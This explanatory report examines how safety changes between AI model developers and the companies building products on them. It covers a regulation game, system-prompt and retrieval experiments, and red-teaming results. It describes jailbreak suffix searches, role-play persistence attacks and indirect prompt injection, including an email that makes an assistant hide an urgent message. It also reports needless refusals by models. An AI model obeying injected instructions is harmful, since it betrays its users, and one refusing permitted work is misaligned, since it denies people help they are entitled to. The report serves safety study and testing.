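The first version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues includes a simple game about safety alone. It has one developer and one integrator, and proceeds in four steps:

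1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The developer brings the model to safety level *b*₀, which costs it *c*₀*b*₀².
3. The integrator raises the product's safety to *b*₁, which costs it *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)².
4. The product earns *r* × *b*₁. The developer receives a share *d* of this revenue and the integrator gets the rest.

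Their profits are therefore:

Developer: *d* × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₀*b*₀²

Integrator: (1 − *d*) × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

Suppose that *c*₀, *c*₁ and *r* are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each extra unit of safety earns the integrator 0.5. It keeps adding safety until the next small improvement would cost more than it earns, which happens at 0.25. The developer knows this, makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

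Now the regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.40 for the finished product and sets no minimum for the model. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40 because the developer stops investing. If the developer invests nothing, the integrator has to provide the whole 0.40 itself. That costs the integrator 0.16 and its share of the revenue is 0.20, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer earns 0.20 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before.

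Without the rule, the developer could not have gained from this. If it had invested nothing, the integrator would have added no more than its usual 0.25, and the developer would have earned only 0.125. The rule guarantees that the integrator will make up more of the difference.

The table compares this rule with others. The first and last rows are examples from the paper, and the rest follow from the same formulas.

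| Minimum safety level | Model's safety | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Product 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Model 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Model 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, a minimum safety level for the product alone lowers safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer but leaves the integrator doing nearly all the safety work while the developer keeps the profit. A minimum of 0.40 for the model instead of the product raises final safety to 0.65.

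With the two minimums in the last row, the product is twice as safe as without rules and both companies earn more. An informal agreement could not achieve this. If the developer invested 0.50 and trusted the integrator to reach 1.00, the integrator would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The developer would then earn only 0.125, so it would not make the investment. A binding rule for both solves this problem because each can rely on the other to do its part. But even with rules for both, safety can still fall if the minimum for the model is very low and the one for the product is weak.

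Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple game, some weak rule for the product alone will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. Letting the companies negotiate the split after they learn about the rule doesn't prevent this. Such rules still backfired in some of the 49,686 games the researchers simulated.

A fuller version of the game adds a second quality, performance, which also costs money and earns revenue. Laufer and colleagues find the same effect whenever both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. The result holds if improving one quality makes the other cheaper, doesn't change its cost, or makes it only moderately more expensive.

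### What the result depends on

In the game, safety is a single quantity that both companies add to, so an integrator can replace whatever the developer leaves out by paying for it. This is plausible for a filter that blocks insults, which either company could build, but less plausible for a model that attackers can easily manipulate, because a carmaker may be unable to fix that however much it spends. A developer would have less to gain from cutting safety work if it knew that its customers could not make up for the cuts.

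The backfiring result also requires a developer that profits from the integrator's product. DeepSeek gets no share of the revenue from a car that runs a free copy of R1. If the developer's share in the example is zero, it invests nothing even without a rule and the integrator provides the full 0.50, so a minimum of 0.40 changes nothing. The result therefore does not apply to many of the products from the 2025 wave. DeepSeek still has reasons to care about safety that the game does not include, such as its reputation and its own app. Hosted models fit the game better, although their suppliers usually charge by the token rather than take a share of sales.

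Without regulation, the market must also reward some safety. If customers paid only for performance, neither company would invest in safety, so no rule could reduce that investment. Laufer defines a weak rule as one set at or below the level of safety that companies would have reached anyway. Once a real rule exists, nobody can observe that level directly, so it is hard to tell whether the rule is weak.

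In the game, the integrator can add safety but never remove it. This leaves out the case that worries Williams and colleagues, in which fine-tuning damages the developer's safeguards. The proofs also cover only one developer and one integrator. If a new rule applied to only a few of a developer's thousands of customers, the developer might hesitate to weaken its model in response, since the other customers would then have a worse product. Laufer and colleagues leave competition between several companies for future work.

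The final assumption is that both companies know exactly how safe the model is and what the other will do, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. The accountability horizon makes all of this doubtful in practice. An integrator that can't measure the safety of the model it buys may not notice that the developer has cut back on safety, and the product could then fall below the minimum without anyone knowing.

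Laufer does not present the game as a measurement of any existing law, but it is a good reason to ask, before adding a duty for integrators, what developers would stop doing in response. In the European Union, duties for model developers are now in force and most product duties are postponed. This is closer to the row in which only the model has a minimum, where the game predicts no backfiring.

### Testing how the layers interact

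To apply a minimum safety level to a real product, someone has to test it. Neumann and Singh, who gave the example of the workplace support chatbot, want evaluations to cover what they call a "cascade", in which one component's output changes what the next one does. Singh also worked on the 2023 paper about the accountability horizon, and the new argument applies that paper's concern to testing.

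They list five kinds of change that a component can make. It can add information or abilities, as a retrieval layer does, alter the model's behaviour, bring in details about the user, block material, or change how the answer looks. Suppose the car's manual explains how to switch off lane assist and then warns against doing so on a wet road. The retrieval layer finds the right passage, but the system prompt limits replies to two sentences, and the model leaves out the warning. The driver gets a dangerous answer even though each component worked as intended.

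A tester could catch this by asking the finished assistant the question and comparing its reply with the manual. To find the cause, the tester would need a record of the exact version of every component and of what each one received and passed on, and would then repeat the request with one component changed at a time. If a longer reply limit restores the warning, the carmaker can fix the fault without changing the model. This method could fail if two components were each enough to cause the fault, because changing either one alone would not remove it.

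Finding unknown problems before launch is harder. If a car's assistant has six components with two possible versions of each, there are 64 combinations. Testing each with 500 requests takes 32,000 runs, not counting repeats to allow for the model's varying answers. A tester could instead start from one standard version and change only one or two components at a time. That leaves 22 combinations and 11,000 runs, but it would miss a fault that appears only when three components change. Software can run many of these tests automatically, but someone has to decide which answers are safe, and testing some commands requires a real car or a good simulator.

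Even that assumes a fixed list of components. Neumann and Singh warn that AI agents increasingly choose their tools while they work, so the combination may differ from one request to the next. A tester can restrict which tools the agent may use, or sample its choices, but can't test every combination.

Neumann and Singh propose research into tracking data between components and testing different configurations, but they do not demonstrate a complete method on a live product. It is therefore unknown how many faults such a method would find that ordinary product tests miss. Tracing every step may not be worth the expense for a simple chatbot with one prompt and a few documents. It is more useful when several suppliers can change their parts independently and might disagree about who should repair a fault.

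The integrator is again the obvious candidate to run such an evaluation, because it controls the prompt and tools and can record what passes between most components. It would still need suppliers to keep old versions available for comparison and to disclose what their filters changed. If the model's weights are open, the integrator can keep the exact model and rerun it, but this doesn't help it examine another company's speech recogniser or search service.

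An upstream developer could test its model with some typical prompts and tools, but not with thousands of private configurations. A regulator can make limited comparisons, as Chinese officials can with their two test accounts. An independent auditor would need permission from every supplier in the chain. Some suppliers could legitimately refuse full access, because attackers can use the details of safety instructions to get around them. A large carmaker could require the necessary access in its contracts, but a small clinic that buys a finished assistant would probably have to rely on the seller to run the evaluation and share the results.

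## Experiments on system prompts

An integrator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, without retraining the model or asking its supplier, so the prompt is an obvious place to try to improve a product's safety. It is also one of the easier layers to study, because a researcher can change only the prompt and keep the model and the requests the same. Such experiments mostly leave out retrieved documents, tools and filters, so they can show how a prompt changes a model's answers but not how safe a finished product is.

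### Caution and discrimination

If a new system prompt makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often, the model may have become better at distinguishing them from harmless ones, or it may just refuse all kinds of requests more often. Similarly, a smoke alarm may catch more fires because it has a better sensor, or because it is set to be more sensitive, in which case burnt toast will also set it off more often.

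Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two explanations with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. It starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. A function called z turns each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Two measures follow:

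Discriminability: *d*′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Refusal criterion: *c* = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability is the gap between the model's refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests. When it is zero, the model refuses both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant the model is to refuse anything, so a lower *c* means more refusals of both kinds.

### The same requests under 72 prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight kinds of prompt, each with a different priority. One kind told the model to answer directly, another to refuse unsafe requests, and others to ask about unclear requests, rely on evidence or offer safe alternatives. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one stated when it applied, and the most detailed also covered what to do in uncertain cases. They worded each of these versions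 three ways, for a total of 72 prompts.

Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt, and three leading commercial models received a much smaller set. The safe requests, such as how to kill a process on a computer, were written to sound dangerous, so models refuse them more often than ordinary questions.

The prompts mainly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.302 under "refuse" prompts and 0.553 under "answer" prompts and moved in the same direction for all 13 models. Discriminability changed much less. It was 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts, but most other differences between kinds of prompt were not statistically significant, and their direction varied by model.

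Clearer prompts made models more cautious but not reliably more accurate. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with the most detailed ones, while discriminability stayed close to 2.4. The added caution is a little surprising, because some of the detailed prompts told models not to refuse harmless requests.

Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = *d*′/2 − *c* and z(FA) = −*d*′/2 − *c*. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4 under a "refuse" prompt, z(H) is 1.2 − 0.302 = 0.898, or a refusal rate of about 82% for unsafe requests. For safe requests, z(FA) is −1.2 − 0.302 = −1.502, or a refusal rate of about 6.7%. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

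| System prompt | Criterion | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" prompts | 0.553 | 74% | 4.0% |
| "Refuse" prompts | 0.302 | 82% | 6.7% |
| Vague prompts of all kinds | 0.506 | 76% | 4.4% |
| Most detailed prompts of all kinds | 0.363 | 80% | 5.9% |

An integrator can therefore use a system prompt to choose, to some extent, which mistakes its product makes, but it shouldn't expect the prompt to make the model better at spotting danger. Which mistakes are worse depends on the product. Many needless refusals might be acceptable in a homework app for children, but they can be dangerous in a car, as when a model in bench tests by Feakins and colleagues refused an instruction to stop.

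Changing the model can reduce both kinds of mistake. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a *d*′ of 1.79, and Google's larger Gemma 4 31B had a *d*′ of 3.02. At the average criterion of 0.43, Llama would refuse about 68% of unsafe requests and 9% of safe ones, while Gemma would refuse about 86% and 3%.

China's 2025 standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of permitted ones, which takes a *d*′ of about 3.3. At a *d*′ of 2.4, a prompt strict enough to reach 95% would also make the model refuse more than a fifth of permitted questions. The standard uses different questions, which may be easier to tell apart, so these figures don't predict which models would pass. But if a model misses both thresholds, rewriting its prompt is unlikely to be enough.

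Two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had the lowest scores, 1.18 and 0.98. DeepSeek built the lower-scoring one on Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.29 in the same experiment. This is a warning for companies that chose a small distilled model in 2025, but the test may have been unfair to these two models. Gupta and Tanwisuth limited the open-weight models to 512 tokens per response, and models derived from R1 often write more than that before they reach an answer.

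### How far to trust the refusal figures

Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a response to an unsafe request as a non-refusal even if it asked the user a question or offered safe help. About a third of all responses asked for clarification. The 74% refusal rate in the table therefore doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help in the other 26% of cases.

Llama 3.1 8B also did the first round of judging, using only the responses and not the requests. A human rater checked 105 responses and agreed with the automated system on 72 (68.6%). They agreed on 18 of the 21 responses the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 the rater called safe help. The results on refusals are therefore more reliable than those on safe help.

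There is little evidence on the strongest models. The refusal analysis includes only 28 to 30 requests each for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of those were unsafe, so each one accounted for 12.5 percentage points of a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests. Prompts still changed the criterion more than discriminability in that comparison, but the sample is too small to rank the three models.

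Prompts did affect how models responded when they didn't refuse. Under "clarify" prompts, the share of responses that asked a question rose from 32% to 47%. Under "safe help" prompts, the share that offered a safe alternative rose from 2.8% to 6.8%, though the judge was poor at identifying safe alternatives.

### Safety prompts on reasoning models

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested a long safety prompt on Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. The prompt covers self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. It tells the model to decline kindly, suggest a practical step and mention professional help. In 500 test cases from these areas, 95% of responses pointed to outside help, compared with 65% under a one-line prompt. The long prompt changed how the model refuses, but nobody has tested whether that change helps people in a crisis.

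The long prompt had a less impressive effect on refusals. On a separate set of requests, it raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% with no prompt to 78.5%, but it also raised needless refusals from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, *d*′ rose from 1.34 to 1.50. The one-line prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", already reached 1.49, so the long prompt made the model more cautious than the one-line prompt did, but barely better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

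The results were worse on a second model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. Needless refusals also doubled, but safety improved much less, and *d*′ fell from 1.34 to 1.03.

Barmina and colleagues also reworded harmful requests in 19 ways, including several kinds of persuasion. When the request came with a logical argument, the 27B model complied 59.3% of the time without a prompt and 46.2% with the safety prompt. For requests backed by supposed evidence, compliance fell from 45.2% to 35.0%. On plainly worded requests, the safety prompt did no better than the one-line prompt (13.6% compliance against 13.2%).

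The length of the prompt may also have reduced accuracy on some tasks. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 62% with the one-line prompt to 57% with the long one. Scores on a broad knowledge test did not fall, so an integrator that checked only that test would have missed the drop.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a different experiment, which used long texts that imply a harmful aim without stating it. The researchers added a prompt that asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding.

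| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 59.0% → 78.5% | 13.2% → 24.0% | Barmina and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 59.5% → 67.0% | 13.6% → 27.6% | Barmina and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% | Fu and colleagues |
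| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% | Fu and colleagues |

Barmina and colleagues counted refusals, while Fu and colleagues also counted responses that failed to carry out the harmful aim. The two groups also used different harmless requests.

GPT-4.1 is the exception. It gave far more safe responses without refusing more harmless requests, which extra caution alone can't explain. Its needless refusals fell slightly, by about five responses out of 300. Perhaps the prompt helped by giving the model a specific check it would otherwise have skipped. The requests in the study by Gupta and Tanwisuth were mostly short and stated their purpose, so there was less for such a check to find. If this explanation is right, a prompt that points to a particular overlooked danger may be more useful than a general instruction to be safe. GPT-5.2's gain still came with almost six times as many needless refusals.

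Integrators with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model. Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned the 27B model on the responses they wanted. It then complied with almost none of the reworded harmful requests, but on the separate set it refused only 17% of the unsafe requests, down from 59%. The training seems to have made the model safer on requests that resembled its examples and less safe on others.

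*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the model picks each next word. The method compares the model's word probabilities with and without an extremely strict safety prompt, and uses the difference to make a refusal more or less likely. Across five datasets, it cut needless refusals by 10.35% on average and very slightly increased refusals of malicious requests.

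In *Sysformer* (2025), Sharma, Jin and colleagues trained a small add-on that adjusts the system prompt to each request. They report large gains in refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones, but only on models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The adjusted prompt is a set of numbers rather than text, so an auditor could not read it directly. A company that calls a hosted model usually can't use this method, because it has no access to the model's internals.

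### Prompts full of company rules

A real product's system prompt usually has several priorities. It may have to cover medical questions, refunds, rival brands and when to involve a human. Companies rarely publish these prompts, so researchers mostly write imitations.

In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations, including a carmaker and a government body. The group includes two researchers at BMW. Each organisation's prompt listed what its assistant could and could not do. The carmaker's assistant, for example, could discuss published safety ratings but could not mention other manufacturers. All seven models in the main comparison correctly handled at least 97% of plainly allowed requests, but they correctly handled between 13% and 40% of plainly forbidden requests and between 3% and 20% of disguised ones.

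These low scores probably exaggerate the problem. To pass, a model had to refuse explicitly as well as obey the rules. If a driver asks how the car compares with a rival's and the assistant talks only about its own brand, it obeys the rule but fails the test because it never refused. GPT-5 had the highest score on allowed requests and the lowest on forbidden ones, which might mean that it often redirected the conversation instead of refusing.

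Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, counted only clear violations and got a very different result. They tested 1,100 prohibitions from 30 industries on six models. Models broke the rules in about 10% to 19% of responses to forbidden requests when the rules weren't in the prompt, and in 0.2% to 3.9% when they were. A prompt can greatly reduce violations of rules such as a ban on editing students' essays, because a model usually has no other way to learn that a company has such a rule.

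Models make more errors when several rules apply at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan, tested models on prompts for 30 invented companies, each with about 29 rules. It compared requests that involved several rules with requests that tested the same rules separately. Five models made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of the separate cases and in 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined ones.

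In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, and the assistant has to describe the products without giving personal medical advice. Models often did only one of these. They had most trouble with rules that required a step before answering, such as checking a condition. Longer questions were not noticeably harder, so the difficulty seems to come from combining the rules.

Error rates for the nine models in the full comparison ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. A version of Doubao, the ByteDance model in many Chinese cars, reached 43.9%. Liu and colleagues designed the questions to expose mistakes, so these are not the error rates ordinary customers would see. The error rate was 32% with their full method, but 4% when a model wrote test questions straight from the rules, without the method for finding difficult combinations. An integrator that tests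 its prompt one rule at a time could easily miss these mistakes and conclude that the prompt works.

Liu and colleagues also examined 1,000 human-labelled cases from chatbots in use, and 47.6% involved more than one rule. Errors were about three times as frequent in those cases as in the rest.

### Personas, and the same prompt on another model

Many products give their assistant a persona, which can change more than its tone. The effect can be harmless. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports that when a system prompt told Anthropic's Opus model it was a librarian, the model failed to write code in a fifth of cases and added disclaimers in most. GPT-5.5 effectively ignored the persona. But personas chosen to cause harm can do serious damage. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), system prompts with personas likely to go along with harmful requests led three models to give harmful responses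 65% to 89% of the time.

When a supplier replaces a hosted model that a carmaker uses, the carmaker's system prompt stays the same but may have a different effect. An instruction that the old model ignored could start to suppress useful answers. The product would not crash, so the carmaker might learn of the change only from complaints. This could happen even if the supplier's tests show that the new model is safer.

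### Users who push against the rules

Most of these tests used a single request. Varshney and colleagues also tried conversations in which another AI model used up to five strategies to get around a rule, with up to seven turns for each. At least one strategy succeeded for 25% of the rules with GPT-4o, the most resistant of the six models, and for 84% with Qwen3 8B. Role-play was among the most effective approaches.

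The rule-breaking came mainly from the user's persistence in adapting requests, rather than from the length of the conversation. When a few harmless questions came before a forbidden one, with no attempt to adapt, five of the six models broke the rules no more often than with a single request, and the sixth did so 7.9% of the time instead of 3.9%. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the automated judge agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact percentages may not hold for current products. Few customers are this determined, but a single one could get a public chatbot to break its rules.

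*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends enforcing rules that must hold every time with ordinary software rather than a request to the model, because "the same model cannot guard itself." Vehicle software that blocks the lane-assist command at speed is one example. It is much harder to write code that decides whether an answer about diabetes amounts to medical advice. For rules like that, the integrator still has to rely partly on the prompt, and should test it with requests that involve several rules and with users who don't give up after the first refusal.

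## Experiments on retrieval

Integrators usually add a retrieval layer to make answers more accurate, so that an assistant can use this year's manual instead of what the model learned in training. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models and found that retrieval did not make most of them safer, even though answering from approved documents would seem to give a model fewer chances to produce a dangerous answer.

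### Eleven models with and without documents

An and colleagues collected 5,592 questions that they thought a model should not answer. The questions cover 16 kinds of harm, including malware, fraud, privacy violations and personal financial advice. They told each model to answer every question using only its own knowledge, and then again using only five paragraphs that a keyword search had picked from the English Wikipedia. Allowing both sources gave nearly the same results as allowing only the paragraphs. Another AI model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were unsafe.

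The researchers also checked the paragraphs. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five contained a harmful answer. The table calls these "safe documents".

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With documents | With safe documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
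| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% |

The "With documents" column is a weighted average. Llama 3 8B, for example, gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe documents and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones, so its overall rate is 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%.

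Eight models became clearly less safe when given documents. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without the safety training, was already quite unsafe without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers stayed at about 1%, so the effect is not inevitable. Llama 3 8B also gave unsafe answers in more categories, going from seven of the 16 without documents to all 16 with them.

Llama Guard 2 makes mistakes, and it agreed with another automated judge in only 85% of cases. But it judged the answers both with and without documents, so its mistakes could explain the jump from 0.3% to 9.2% only if the documents made false alarms much more likely.

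### Why safe documents can lead to unsafe answers

An and colleagues looked for the cause in the model, the documents and the model's skill at using documents. The choice of model clearly matters, since models that were safer without documents were mostly safer with them too.

Unsafe documents make unsafe answers more likely, but they were too rare to explain most of the increase. About 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came after safe documents. The higher rate of unsafe answers after unsafe documents may also come partly from the questions, because most of the unsafe documents turned up for questions about malware.

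Gemma's rate was low because it often failed to find anything in the documents, which made it look safe. When An and colleagues asked it harmless questions and supplied paragraphs that contained the answer, it refused 22% of the time and got only 42.5% right, the worst score of the eleven models.

Using fewer documents helped only a little. A single paragraph could make a model noticeably less safe, and adding more generally made it worse.

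An and colleagues read a sample of the answers to find out why safe documents could have this effect. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading the police. In other cases it added harmful details from memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the model treats such a request as a summarising task, which its safety training did not cover, and then tries to be as helpful as it can.

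Their tests fit this explanation but do not establish it. They never paired the harmful questions with irrelevant documents, so any extra text might have had the same effect. They also did not test whether documents simply raise the refusal criterion, as some system prompts do.

### Attacks on the bare model

Documents also change the results of adversarial tests, or red-teaming. An and colleagues tested two automated methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Both methods search for text that, when added to a harmful question, gets the model to answer it. The tests used 50 questions that each model had refused both with and without documents.

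The text that worked on the Llama model alone mostly failed when the model also had documents. Running the search with the documents included gave better results, but the added text also changed which paragraphs the retrieval layer returned, and the success rate fell again. Mistral showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

As a result, the attacks in a supplier's red-team report may fail on an integrator's product, and the product may give a harmful answer to a plain question that the bare model refused.

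### Separating the effects of different documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran the comparison with irrelevant documents that the earlier study lacked. They wrote 346 harmful questions with the help of an AI model, each based on a particular Wikipedia article. Instead of relying on a search, they gave the documents directly to five small open-weight models, under four conditions:

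- no documents
- the article that contains all or part of the harmful answer
- two or three articles on the same subject that don't contain the answer
- random articles on harmless subjects, usually three

The percentages in the table show how often a response contained the harmful information. The last column is based on a separate harm rating by three automated judges.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles | Judged harm with related articles, compared with no documents |
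|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | About the same or lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | About the same or lower |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | About the same or lower |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | Slightly higher, but still low |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | Higher |

Providing a document that contained the answer made every model much more likely to give it. All five used documents well, answering 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly when they had the right article. The lower figures for Llama and Phi in the second column therefore probably reflect caution, unlike the older Gemma's low rate in the study by An and colleagues.

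Random articles gave the safest results, so extra text does not by itself make a model unsafe. But the test of length is imperfect, because in the one full example that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print, the random articles contain about 8,300 characters and the related ones about 33,900.

The effect of related articles depends on the model. Qwen refused one question outright when it had no documents. With related articles, it noted that they did not contain the answer, then supplied the harmful steps from memory. With random articles, it noted that the answer was missing and stopped. This is the second pattern that An and colleagues noticed, but only Qwen showed it strongly here.

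It is unclear why An and colleagues found a problem in so many more models, but the questions may be part of the reason. Those in RAG-Safety-Bench mostly ask for particular facts, and a model that doesn't know them has little to add. The earlier set also included requests for speeches and guides, which a model can write from general knowledge.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also distinguish refusals made because a request is dangerous from refusals made because the documents don't contain the answer. The second kind became more common with related articles and more common still with random ones. It offers little protection, because it can disappear once someone adds the missing document.

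The choice of judge can change the result too. For questions about fraud and scams, one judge flagged 0.2% of responses as unsafe and another flagged 16.2%. An integrator using only the first judge would conclude that it had almost no problem with fraud.

The experiment ran once, in English, without the filters and safety prompts that a real product might have. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service. An integrator that wants to run this test on a hosted model may need its supplier's permission.

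### Assistants that search for themselves

An assistant with access to the web can retrieve pages that its integrator has never seen. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl et al., 2025) compared five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without retrieval and 57% in one of the open-web setups. Its answers to questions about social groups also became more stereotyped.

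A safety prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's refusals on that set to 73%, but it did not help a small Qwen model with requests that invited discrimination. Web search had reduced that model's refusals of such requests from 79% to 43%, and the prompt made no difference. When Yu and colleagues tripled the share of relevant documents that one assistant found, its safety hardly changed.

Many assistants decide for themselves whether to search and what to search for. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tested this kind of assistant on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B on 313 harmful requests:

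| Version | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 14.3% |
| Retrieval for every request | 51.0% |
| Assistant that chooses when to search | 27.3% |
| The same assistant, trained to answer factual questions better | 36.3% |
| Trained assistant, with unsafe searches blocked | 31.1% |
| Trained assistant, with unsafe documents removed | 35.2% |
| Assistant trained for both accuracy and safety | 0.2% |

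Training for accuracy made the assistant more useful and less safe, while the filters hardly helped. Training for both accuracy and safety removed almost all the harmful answers, and accuracy on a trivia test stayed at 54.9%. This worked less well on a model with 3 billion parameters, where harmful answers fell from 63.5% to 15.0%. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, was no less safe as a search assistant in the first place.

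Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that even a web page that warns against a harmful act can make a model more likely to help with it. They paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and scored the responses of eight open-weight models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help). The average score was 1.72 with an irrelevant page, 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with a page that opposed the act and 2.91 with one that enabled it.

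In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one after reading a page about evacuation procedures, which contained no threat to copy. When Nawal and colleagues masked the words specific to the harmful subject in such pages, the models went back to refusing. This is better evidence than An and colleagues had that a relevant document can bring out harmful knowledge the model already has.

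The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models tested. Opposing pages raised the score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

Nawal and colleagues also tried several common safeguards. Summarising the pages or splitting them into short passages left the models less safe than they were without retrieval. A filter that examined only the pages missed most of those that enabled harm. A filter that examined the request and the page together caught 86.1% of the harmful pairs and blocked none of the 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral request for a summary, this second filter flagged only 35.0% of the same pages, so its decisions depended mainly on the request.

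### Instructions hidden in documents

Some documents, unlike those discussed so far, are written to manipulate the assistant. Because instructions and documents reach the model as one text, it can mistake a sentence in a document for a command. Suppose an assistant summarises a person's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to mark an urgent message as read. The assistant may obey and leave the urgent message out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses a deadline. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection.

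Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with the UK and US government AI institutes and several AI companies, and report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant both took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply.

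Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario it took part in. The participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound, although a real attacker can try more than once. One template worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so discovering a single template could threaten many products.

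*INFUSE* (October 2026) found a higher average attack success rate across the models it tested, at 19.6% of runs according to an AI judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks. The attacks also made the assistants worse at their tasks. GPT-4o-mini, for example, completed 62.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 77.5% without.

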